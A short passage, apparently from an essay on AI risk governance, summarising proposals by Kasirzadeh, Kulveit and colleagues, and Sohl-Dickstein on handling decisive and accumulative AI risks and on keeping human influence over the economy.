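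Kasirzadeh makes a similar distinction for governance, recommending central control for decisive risk, like the international monitoring of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, the proposal is to have many separate bodies watch their own sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for systemic risk.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing income from AI. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly temporary, because companies will try harder to evade limits that cost them more money, and countries that hold back may fall behind those that don't. Making each AI system do what its designers want would not be enough either, since people could still lose their influence. The researchers conclude that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing that.

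Present harms may also matter to people who worry only about superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein points out that early disruption can damage the institutions needed to handle later risks. For example, a government that has just lost the public's trust over its welfare software will find it harder to win support for emergency controls on a dangerous model.
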